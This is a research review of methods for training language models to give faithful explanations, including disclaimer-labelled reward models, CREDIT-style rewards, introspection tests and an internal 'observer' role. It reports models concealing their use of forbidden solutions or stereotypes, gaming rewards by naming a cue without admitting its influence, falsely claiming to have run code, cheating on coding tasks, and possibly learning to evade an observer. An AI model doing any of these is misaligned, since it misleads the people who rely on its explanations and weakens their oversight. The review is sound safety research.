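Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two tests of whether preference training teaches concealment. In Math Book, the prompt contains an algebra problem and a set of solved problems that includes it, and tells the model not to use the solutions. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun for a sentence about, for example, a client and a toolmaker, and the prompt tells it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. Only Math Book has a planted cue, because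 the profession in BiasQA is part of the question. To make the counterfactual inputs, they replaced the solution to the problem asked with one to an unrelated problem, and the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

The first test checked which responses the reward model scored highly. A larger model wrote three responses to each of 200 Math Book problems: a wrong one, a correct one that admitted using the solutions, and a correct one that did not admit it. When the prompt said not to use the solutions, the reward model scored the correct response that admitted using them well below the one that did not. When the prompt contained no instruction about the solutions, both correct responses scored highly. Penalising a broken instruction is reasonable, but the reward model could do so only when the response admitted breaking it.

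The simplest way to use a reward model is to sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. With 16 samples from Llama 3.1 8B, this raised Math Book accuracy from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. Part of that gain did not come from using the solution, because accuracy without it rose even more, narrowing the gap between the two conditions from 18.8 to 15.0 points. BiasQA gives clearer evidence of concealment. Stereotypical choices rose from 56.7 to 72.4 percent and the gap between the original and neutral sentences widened from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose by only 7 points.

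### Giving the reward model an influence label

To correct this, Ferreira and colleagues left the reward model unchanged but added a disclaimer to its input when the forbidden feature had probably affected the answer. For each response, they sampled one answer to the counterfactual input. If the two answers differed, they appended a disclaimer such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the response before scoring it. A stricter version added the disclaimer only if the feature favoured the original answer and not the counterfactual one.

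They then trained Llama by direct preference optimisation, with the best-scoring of ten responses as the preferred text and the worst as the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of test questions with an unfaithful explanation, where the model gave the favoured answer only when the feature was present and did not acknowledge the feature. Each answer is the majority answer from 16 samples.

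| Setting and reward model | Before training | Ordinary reward | Disclaimer if answers differ | Stricter disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, 27B | 27.2 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 32.5 |
| Math Book, 8B | 27.2 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 31.6 |
| BiasQA, 27B | 14.1 | 25.0 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| BiasQA, 8B | 14.1 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

The ordinary reward increased concealment in three of the four rows, but concealment fell in the last, so the effect depends on what the reward model penalises.

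The disclaimers worked well in BiasQA but hardly at all in Math Book, and noise is a likely reason. The model's accuracy without the solution was around 55 percent, so many pairs of single answers may have differed by chance and produced false disclaimers. When the reward model only selected among 16 responses, the stricter rule closed 41 percent of the gap between performance with and without the feature in Math Book and 71 percent in BiasQA. The simpler rule closed 9 and 32 percent. But the stricter rule requires knowing which answer the feature favours, which may be unknown when the factor wasn't planted.

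In a control, adding the disclaimer to every response had little effect, which suggests that the label mattered rather than the wording of the disclaimer.

The disclaimer goes on influenced responses whether or not they already admit the influence. This removes the advantage of hiding the influence but gives no advantage to admitting it. When the models trained with the disclaimers gave their single most probable response, they still solved 19 to 24 percentage points more Math Book problems with the solution than without it. At most 5.2 percent of those responses admitted using the solution. Ferreira and colleagues also knew in advance which feature to remove. They suggest having one model look for features from a prepared list and another rewrite the prompt without them, but this would miss any feature not on the list.

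### Paying for agreement with a measurement

Cheah and colleagues use no reward model. They give an explanation one point if it mentions an insertion that measurably influenced the answer, or omits one that did not. They use two kinds of insertion. The first is a planted cue that attributes a wrong answer to the user or to a friend, relative, colleague, teacher or "people". The second is a random word, usually an adjective or adverb, filtered for naturalness much as in the experiments by Siegel and colleagues. The resulting text can still read oddly, as in "a tutorially organized fashion".

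A random word falls between a planted cue and a natural factor. The experimenter inserted it, so she knows what to test and can delete it cleanly. But nobody chose it to push the model towards a particular answer, so she can't predict whether it will affect the model's answer or in which direction.

For training, Cheah and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. The model writes 16 explanations for one answer, and each explanation gets an advantage:

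advantage = (its reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes explanations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a teacher's opinion changed the answer and only one of the 16 explanations mentions the teacher, that explanation gets an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. If none mentions the teacher, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that mentions such opinions 5 percent of the time would produce at least one mention in 56 percent of groups.

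The reward is a stand-in for a score that exists only for a whole dataset, the correlation between influence and mention. Let h be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention and f the share of non-influential ones. If half the insertions are influential, then

correlation = (h − f) / ( 2√( m(1 − m) ) ), where m = (h + f)/2

The average reward on such data equals balanced accuracy. The best result on the kinds of question used in training was a correlation of 0.664. If omissions and false attributions were equally common, this would mean a rate of about 17 percent for each.

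| Model and insertion | Test questions, before → after | Held-out tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, suggested answers | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, suggested answers | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The highest score on held-out tasks, 0.691, comes from one model and one kind of insertion. Training on random words, which are closer to natural factors, gave almost no benefit on new tasks.

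Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also weak. Training on suggestions raised Llama's correlation on random words from 0.048 to 0.178 but left Qwen's at 0.21. Training on random words raised Llama's correlation on answers that involve a suggestion from 0.038 to 0.057, a difference within the margin of error. The paper's text gives this last figure as 0.178, but its results show that 0.178 is Llama's correlation on random words after training on suggestions.

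Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways of gaming the reward. A model might copy large parts of the prompt so that the inserted word appears in its explanation. They measured the share of each explanation's words that also occur in the prompt and found no significant increase among explanations that correctly mentioned the insertion. A model might also write less, to avoid mentioning an irrelevant word by accident. Explanations did become shorter, especially those that didn't mention the insertion. The researchers call this strategy risk-averse and note that it may remove context that a human reader needs.

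### Mentioning a colleague without admitting anything

A larger loophole is that an explanation can earn the reward by mentioning the cue without acknowledging its influence. One question asked whether a cyclist riding down the road was fixing his bike. Qwen answered "no" when the prompt contained no cue, but "maybe" (option C) when the prompt added that a colleague had chosen that option. Before training, Qwen justified "maybe" by arguing that the text left the question open. After training, it made the same argument and then added "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This explanation earned the full reward, although it presents the colleague as someone who happened to be right. Two other published examples, one from Llama, end the same way.

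Random words leave less room for plausible but false explanations. But when adding the word "robustly" changed Qwen's answer about whether a bike was tied to a sign, its explanation was that the original sentence didn't specify how firmly the bike was tied. The explanation included the word and gave it a believable role.

A stricter detector would close part of the loophole. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces word matching with a judge model that looks for an explicit statement of influence. That judge agreed with human annotators 80 percent of the time and tended to find acknowledgments that were not there. If its verdicts were used as a training signal, they would reward text that only resembles an acknowledgment, and a model could learn to produce it.

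A false explanation can also score well when its content is tested by experiment. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a hint that contradicts its explanation, scores the explanation by how much the model's prediction shifts, and then revises the explanation to raise the score. But a strong argument could score well even if it played no part in the original answer. In the cyclist example, a hint that the text does describe a repair might well change the answer, even though the colleague's remark had decided the original one. *FaithLM* also reports that its explanations match human reasons more closely, which is a measure of plausibility.

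### When few of the tested factors matter

Even a perfect detector of acknowledgments cannot help if the influence labels are wrong. Labelling errors do the most damage when few of the tested factors have any influence, which is common. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong suggestions swayed leading models on only 0.6 to 5.9 percent of trivia questions.

Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 factors, of which 20 have influence. Her test detects 90 percent of real influences and wrongly reports influence for 4 percent of the other factors, about the rate for ten runs per side on an evenly split answer. She correctly labels 18 factors as influential and wrongly labels 39. The reward therefore pays for an acknowledgment in 57 cases, and in more than two thirds of them the acknowledgment is false. If b is the share of factors with influence, d the detection rate and e the false-positive rate, then

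share of "influential" labels that are wrong = e(1 − b) / [ e(1 − b) + db ]

| Factors with influence | Wrong labels if e = 4% | Wrong labels if e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69% | 35% |
| 10% | 29% | 9% |
| 50% | 4% | 1% |

On the full set of 1,000, a model that never acknowledges anything earns the reward 94 percent of the time and a model that always gives the true verdict earns it 96 percent of the time, so the reward hardly distinguishes them. Zhou and colleagues encountered this problem in their partial replication of Cheah's reward, where about 79 percent of the responses involved no influence and the model acknowledged almost nothing.

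Balancing the data, as Cheah and colleagues do, removes the advantage of silence but makes false positives more harmful. The investigator would keep all 57 factors labelled influential and draw 57 of the 943 labelled non-influential. In this smaller set, 41 percent of the factors that had no influence would be wrongly labelled influential.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how much error GRPO can tolerate. Their key quantity is

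J = (chance that a good response earns the reward) − (chance that a bad one does)

In their model, the average advantage of good responses over bad ones is J divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Errors that leave J above zero slow learning but don't reverse it, while a negative J makes the model worse. When they corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, its progress reversed as J crossed zero. In the example, silence about a factor without influence has a J of 0.92 on the full data and 0.19 after balancing. If the errors are random, the model should still learn the right lesson, but more slowly.

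Errors in influence labels are unlikely to be random, however, because noise produces most false positives where the model was undecided. Suppose all 39 errors fall among 98 undecided cases, an error rate of 40 percent. Balancing keeps all 39 but only about 4 of the 59 undecided cases with correct labels. Among the undecided cases that remain, a false acknowledgment earns the reward 92 percent of the time, and J for silence is −0.83. The best strategy is therefore to credit the factor whenever the model was undecided, even though the test mislabels only 4 percent of non-influential factors overall.

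The studies that Gupta and Joshi review show how much this difference matters. A Qwen model trained with reversed rewards on 40 percent of maths questions still reached 72 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. But when a checker wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python", another model's accuracy fell from 86 to 0.6 percent. That model could learn to produce the word, but the Qwen model could not predict which questions had reversed rewards.

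### Which shortcut each defence blocks

Penalising both omissions and false attributions stops a model from earning reward by acknowledging everything. It also stops the model from earning reward by always staying silent, but only if the data are balanced. The safest way to balance them is to take the non-influential examples from equally undecided questions. Keeping all 59 correct labels in the undecided group would lower the reward for a false acknowledgment there from 92 to 40 percent.

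Fresh counterfactual runs prevent a model from earning rewards by fitting chance results in the original labels. Repeating the test on the 57 positives would cut the number of false positives from 39 to about 2 if the errors were spread evenly. If the errors all came from undecided cases with a 40 percent error rate, about 16 would remain, so those cases need more runs per test.

Runs on the trained model also show whether its labels are out of date. Cheah and colleagues compute influence once, from the original model, and acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the trained model's answers drifting towards the old labels. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the final evaluation uses the original or the trained model's answers. Zhou and colleagues recompute influence for every trained model, which matters because training can change it. In one of their DeepSeek models, wrong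 suggestions overturned 51 percent of correct answers before training and 40 percent after.

Updating the labels during reinforcement learning creates a different shortcut, since a model can ignore the suggestion and so have nothing to disclose. In the partial replication by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.79 during training while acknowledgment barely changed. Cheah and colleagues prevent this by fixing the answer before the model explains it and training only on the explanation.

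Held-out edits reveal when a model has learned a template, such as "mention the teacher when the answer matches the teacher's". New questions with the same kind of cue are not enough to detect this, so a better test uses factors that differ from the training factors in both content and form. Qwen scored 0.69 on held-out tasks whose suggestions were worded as in training, but only 0.21 on random words.

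Training on shuffled labels shows how much of a gain comes from learning the format of an acknowledgment or from training in general. For CREDIT, almost none of the gain came from these sources. Cheah and colleagues report no equivalent run with shuffled rewards, so it is unclear how much the influence labels themselves improved the explanations. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where such a comparison mattered. Random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a maths benchmark by 21 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.

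## Whether trained models report their own causes or make a good guess

A model can score well on influence labels by drawing on its own processing, so that its report depends on what influenced that particular answer, or by learning from the labels which factors usually matter. For example, if a teacher's suggestion nearly always changes the model's answers on hard questions and almost never on easy ones, the model can predict most labels from that rule alone, without any information about its own processing, but it will get the exceptions wrong.

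A good guess may be enough when the factor can be removed from the prompt, because anyone can check the guess by removing the factor and comparing the answers. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that self-explanations are most valuable when no other method can check them. For example, a developer might want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. A model that has learned only which phrases change its answers in ordinary conversations has little basis for answering that question.

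### The cross-training test

*Looking Inward* (2024) introduced what has become the standard test. A target model and a second model both learn from the same labels about the target's behaviour. If the target has privileged access, meaning information about its own processing that another model trained on the same data lacks, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model does. The original experiments used 30,000 training examples about simple properties of a model's response to a hypothetical prompt, such as its second character. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common behaviour. After training, they predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same examples did, although even GPT-4o still could not predict some properties, such as the third word of a response.

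A single comparison can mislead, because the target may simply be the better learner of the two. Running the test in both directions removes this problem. Let a(E, T) be the accuracy of model E at predicting model T. Then for two models A and B

own-model advantage = ½ × [ a(A, A) − a(B, A) + a(B, B) − a(A, B) ]

If A is more capable than B, its extra skill raises a(A, A) and a(A, B) by the same amount and cancels out. If B's behaviour is easier to predict than A's, that difference cancels out too.

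A positive result does not establish what kind of access the model has. A model asked what it would answer without a hint can work out its own answer to the question, using the same knowledge and making the same mistakes, without any information about how the hint affected it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the existing results in roughly this way. It attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and finds no proof that models are aware of their own processing. It also describes a study in which models were better at predicting models similar to themselves, but were no better at predicting themselves than at predicting those similar models.

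### Results that disagree

Karvonen and colleagues ran the test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one copy of each model on 23,944 CHIVE claims about itself and a separate copy on the same number of claims about the other model. On held-out claims (1,497 about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama), the model trained on claims about itself never beat the one trained on claims about the other model.

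Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the same two models and got the opposite result. They added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded the target model's most likely answer with and without it. The explainer model, trained on 12,642 questions, had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and which letter the target would then choose. A prediction counted as correct only if both parts were right.

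The third result comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, which trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour. It also trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same data. It reports AUROC, the chance that a model scores a true case higher than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Study and task | Target | Target predicts itself | Another model predicts it |
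|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, effect of a prompt edit | Qwen3-8B | no advantage | Llama does as well |
| Karvonen and colleagues, effect of a prompt edit | Llama-3.1-8B | no advantage | Qwen does as well |
| Li and colleagues, answer without the hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama) |
| Li and colleagues, answer without the hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% (Qwen) |
| *Introspective Oversight*, five kinds of misbehaviour | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.907 | 0.684 (Inkling), 0.647 (Nemotron) |

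By the formula above, the own-model advantage in the hint task is 16 percentage points, far too large for noise.

Zeng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved self-prediction in three families of open models, on more varied questions than the hint task used, but the gains did not consistently look like introspection.

### What the hint task makes easy

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that a model can do the hint task by answering the question without the hint, because the letter it has to name is its own answer to that version. Another model has to learn from labels where the target model's knowledge differs from its own, which is hard. Guo and colleagues used the same kind of question and found that the correct explanations for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B agreed on only 53 percent of examples.

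Li and colleagues also scored the two parts of the prediction separately. On the yes-or-no part, whether the answer would change, Llama scored 74.2 predicting itself and Qwen scored 71.3 predicting Llama, so most of Llama's advantage came from naming the letter. Qwen kept a lead of 16.5 points on the yes-or-no part, but knowing the letter helps there too, because removing a hint rarely changes an answer that the model would have given anyway. The sizes of the two gaps are not directly comparable because the two directions used different hints. Llama's hint read "The answer to the previous, unrelated question was B", which Li and colleagues chose to get enough cases of each kind.

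CHIVE's claims don't allow this shortcut. Both models see the target's response and the rate of the behaviour on the original prompt. The claim is about how often a behaviour would appear in fresh responses of up to 500 tokens, and the model must answer "Yes" or "No" at once, so it can't write out the alternative response and check it first. An advantage would have to come from some internal trace of why the behaviour occurred, which is closer to what people usually mean by reporting a cause.

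Karvonen and colleagues offer two explanations of their own. The first is that privileged access may be fragile, since *Looking Inward* found none in a hint task with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. That result also counts against the calculator explanation, which predicts an advantage there. The second is that a broad task may need more data. They suggest that a model must learn the target's general habits, which any model can do, before it can pick up any extra signal from its own processing. Those habits are quick to learn when there is only one kind of hint, but 23,944 examples may not be enough to cover thousands of different behaviours. Training both models on several times as many examples would test the second explanation.

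Other experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer's similarity to the model it explains matters more than whether it is the same model. They gave explainers a direction in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and asked what kind of text activates it. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but 74.1 after the researchers trained a layer to translate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format. An explainer can therefore score lower because the activations are in an unfamiliar format.

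### An observer inside the model

*Introspective Oversight* adds two kinds of turn to a chat model's usual user and assistant turns, one for questions about the assistant and one for answers from an "observer". The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and has access to everything the assistant computed, but the assistant never sees these exchanges. Because the roles are separate, training can reward the observer for accuracy alone while still rewarding the assistant for being helpful and agreeable. In one transcript, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked, but the observer identified the fabrication.

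In the first of two training stages, the observer learns from 44,900 question-and-answer pairs. About half ask how the assistant will respond to a prompt, with answers based on five sampled responses. The rest are about responses that the assistant wrote under an instruction, such as to sound like a disappointed museum educator. The observer sees the response but not the instruction.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the observer may reason before it answers. Part of the data comes from running CHIVE on the new model. Instead of a yes-or-no claim, the observer gets the original rate of a behaviour and a description of an edit, and must state the new rate. The reward is the Brier-type score

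reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated rate and y = (k + ½)/(n + 1) for a behaviour that occurs in k of n = 10 responses. The adjustment keeps y away from 0 and 1, which ten responses cannot establish. In one example, a behaviour occurred in 2 of 10 responses to the edited prompt, so y is 0.23. Because the target is a rate, the data can include edits with middling effects, which CHIVE's yes-or-no labels leave out.

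However, CHIVE's data contributed almost nothing to the headline result. The first stage alone reached a mean AUROC of 0.904 according to the paper's main text, or 0.907 according to its appendix. When the observer reasons before answering, the second stage raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, which is about the level of GLM-5.3, a larger outside model that reads the transcript and reasons about it.

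The other ablations had smaller effects. Training on only one half of the first-stage data gave a score of 0.878 or 0.890, depending on which half was used. Training the assistant to answer in the first person, without a separate role, gave 0.877, though that run also had a different second stage. Switching to another model lowers the score much more than any of these changes, which is why the researchers credit privileged access.

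The comparison with other models is weaker than the averages suggest. The appendix gives scores for each evaluation, shown here for the best training run of each outside model. (Inkling-Small's best run there averages 0.663, not the 0.684 in the main text.)

| Evaluation | Observer | Inkling-Small | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's opinion changed the verdict | 0.863 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
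| Wrong answer given under a harmful pretext | 0.814 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
| Cheating on a coding task | 0.985 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
| False claims to be human or to have run code | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Irrelevant stakes shifted an estimate | 0.890 | 0.673 | 0.645 |

On false claims about being human or running code, the two outside models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron, did little better than chance. GLM-5.3, which had no training on the target, scored 0.995 on these claims just by reading the transcripts, so spotting them doesn't require access to the target's internals. Across all five evaluations, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.828, well above both trained models. Inkling-Small and Nemotron must therefore have failed for some reason other than missing information. One possible reason is the answer format, since Inkling-Small often put much of its probability on text other than the permitted answers.

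The first row has better evidence for an own-model advantage. The question there was whether the assistant's verdict on a forum post would change if the user had not given an opinion. The observer scored 0.863, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.697 on a smaller set of the same kind. But GLM-5.3 had not learned from data about the target, and the models that had were poor at the task. A fair test would require training an outside model as capable as GLM-5.3 on the same data, and training Qwen3.6-27B to describe that outside model, so that differences in skill cancel out. In this row, too, the model could form its own verdict on the post and compare it with the one it gave.

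The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or has learned a good model of the assistant, since its training used only behaviour visible from outside.

### Labels that go out of date

Training a model on influence labels changes the model that the labels describe. The *Introspective Oversight* training included regular steps that pulled the assistant's responses back towards the original assistant's, but many of its influence labels still changed. Of 1,721 forum posts on which the user's opinion had clearly swayed the original assistant, it still clearly swayed the trained one on 43.8 percent and clearly failed to sway it on 7.8 percent. The remaining cases no longer met the criteria for either label. Cases with no influence were more stable, and 87.6 percent of 1,779 kept their label. Some of the changes are sampling noise, since a label required at least four of five responses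 to agree, and a borderline case can miss that threshold when resampled even if the model has not changed.

The same study checked its first-stage training answers against new responses from the trained assistant. It reports that 70 percent of the answers about typical behaviour still applied, but only 34 percent of those about hidden traits did. The second figure probably exaggerates how much the model changed, because many of the hidden-trait answers describe or quote one particular response and would not fit a new response from the unchanged model either.

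Despite the drift, the observer scored almost as well on the new assistant (0.899) as on the old one (0.907). The assistant's own answers to follow-up questions improved from 0.776 to 0.892, although the training targeted the observer.

### Introspective coupling

Guo and colleagues studied what a model reports after it has drifted away from its labels. They trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks, with a separate model for each: multiple-choice questions with a hint, forum posts with a system prompt about judging the author, and requests from users whose stated role might affect whether the model refuses. The model learned to say how its response would change without the hint or system prompt. The loss combines this with a term that preserves behaviour:

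L = average of [ −log p(e | q) ] + λ × average of [ KL( p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x) ) ]

Here e is the correct explanation for question q, judged by the original model's behaviour. The second term compares the probabilities that the original model (p₀) and the current model (p) assign to a response y given an ordinary input x. In the main experiments λ is 1.

This term reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it, so some explanations that were correct for the original model are wrong for the trained one. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the training label is "would change to B". If the trained model answers B both times, the correct explanation is now "would remain B". Guo and colleagues collected held-out cases where the old and new explanations differ and checked which one the trained model gave.

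The model's reports matched its current behaviour in 79 percent of these cases for the hints, 82 percent for the forum posts and 63 percent for refusals, even though every label in its training described the old model. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. They also found it in four other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

One objection is that the new behaviour might be easier to explain. To test this, a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B was trained on correct labels for the drifted model. The copy predicted the drifted model's explanations 78.5 percent of the time, while the drifted model itself, trained on outdated labels, did so about 88 percent of the time. This cross-training test is stricter than the others because the two models began with identical weights and the copy had the better labels.

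In another experiment, the model learned answers to nonsense science questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", without any explanations. When these questions came with a hint, the model correctly stated what it would have answered without the hint 90.5 percent of the time. A model that had not learned the nonsense answers could predict them only at chance. The explanations must therefore draw on what the model would currently answer, not on a fixed picture of how it used to behave.

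An experiment on the model's activations supports this. Guo and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same hint but different correct explanations, copied activations from one to the other at many positions, and measured how far each copy moved the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, which suggests that the model computes the answer and the explanation partly in the same way. The correlation was 0.527 in a model trained without the behaviour-preserving term, and 0.20 before any explanation training. These figures are for the answer given with the hint. For the answer without the hint, which the explanation has to name, the effects were smaller and were related in only one of the two copying directions.

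### When coupling fails

Without the behaviour-preserving term, coupling disappeared. The model's answers matched the original model's on only about 54 percent of training questions, compared with 86 percent with the term, and its explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. A small penalty, with λ at about 0.005, was enough to produce coupling.

Guo and colleagues suspected that the labels have to stay roughly true of the model as it changes. To test this, they generated new labels from the current model at every training step and deliberately made a fixed share of them wrong. When at least 70 percent of the labels were correct, the coupling between explanations and behaviour survived. At 60 percent or less, the explanations stopped matching either the old or the new behaviour.

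That threshold comes from a run at five times the usual learning rate, so it is not a general rule. Guo and colleagues chose the higher rate because wrong labels did little damage at the normal one. At the normal rate, they also replaced all of Qwen's labels with Llama's, which were right for Qwen only about half the time. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's labels, though accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent. The wrong labels in the first experiment were also random, whereas errors in real influence labels tend to cluster where the model is undecided.

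Two further results do not fit the hypothesis. Very high learning rates made the model drift far from its labels, yet coupling grew stronger. With LoRA adapters, which train a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model, coupling appeared only at rank 96 and above (rank is the adapter's size). Karvonen and colleagues used rank 64, which might help explain why they found no own-model advantage. But *Introspective Oversight* used rank 32 and reports a large advantage, so rank cannot be the whole explanation.

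These results all concern planted cues, or system prompts that the experimenters chose in advance. The question always specified which text to remove, and each model was trained and tested on a single kind of task. Guo and colleagues also note that the method needs cases where the cue sometimes changes the answer. A role almost never turned Qwen's compliance into refusal, and the model never learned to predict that change.

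### What relabelling would cost

If coupling extended to unplanted factors, a developer could label a model once, add the behaviour-preserving term, and continue with other training while the explanations tracked the model's changing behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested such mixtures with real conversations, unusually warm replies, web text and blunt refusals. Each changed how the model behaved, and the model's explanations then fitted the new behaviour better than the old. A developer could also use labels from a similar model, with some loss of accuracy.

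CHIVE's results give little reason to expect this for the causes it studies. If a model predicts the effect of an edit no better than an outsider with the same training data, it is probably relying on what it learned about its habits from the labels. That knowledge would become outdated when the habits change. The penalty that Karvonen and colleagues used to limit drift suits a developer who adds explanation training last, but it doesn't help with labels collected before other training.

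Refreshing CHIVE's labels would take less work than producing them did, because the edited prompts and the frozen questions already exist. For the 36,824 training claims about Qwen3-8B, running each edited prompt and each original prompt ten more times would require about 590,000 responses and a judge to read them, but no investigator. The new labels would cover only the old behaviours, so finding strange behaviour that appeared during training would still require a new search.

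A developer can also check a sample first by repeating 250 randomly chosen experiments. This takes about 5,000 responses and estimates the share of labels that still hold, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The developer needs to compare the result with a repeat on the unchanged model, because about a tenth of CHIVE's evaluation experiments failed to replicate even without any training in between.

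Getting new labels from a trained observer would take even fewer resources, but the observer's errors would become training targets. *Introspective Oversight* advises against training the assistant on the observer's reports at all, because the assistant could learn to behave in ways the observer fails to report.
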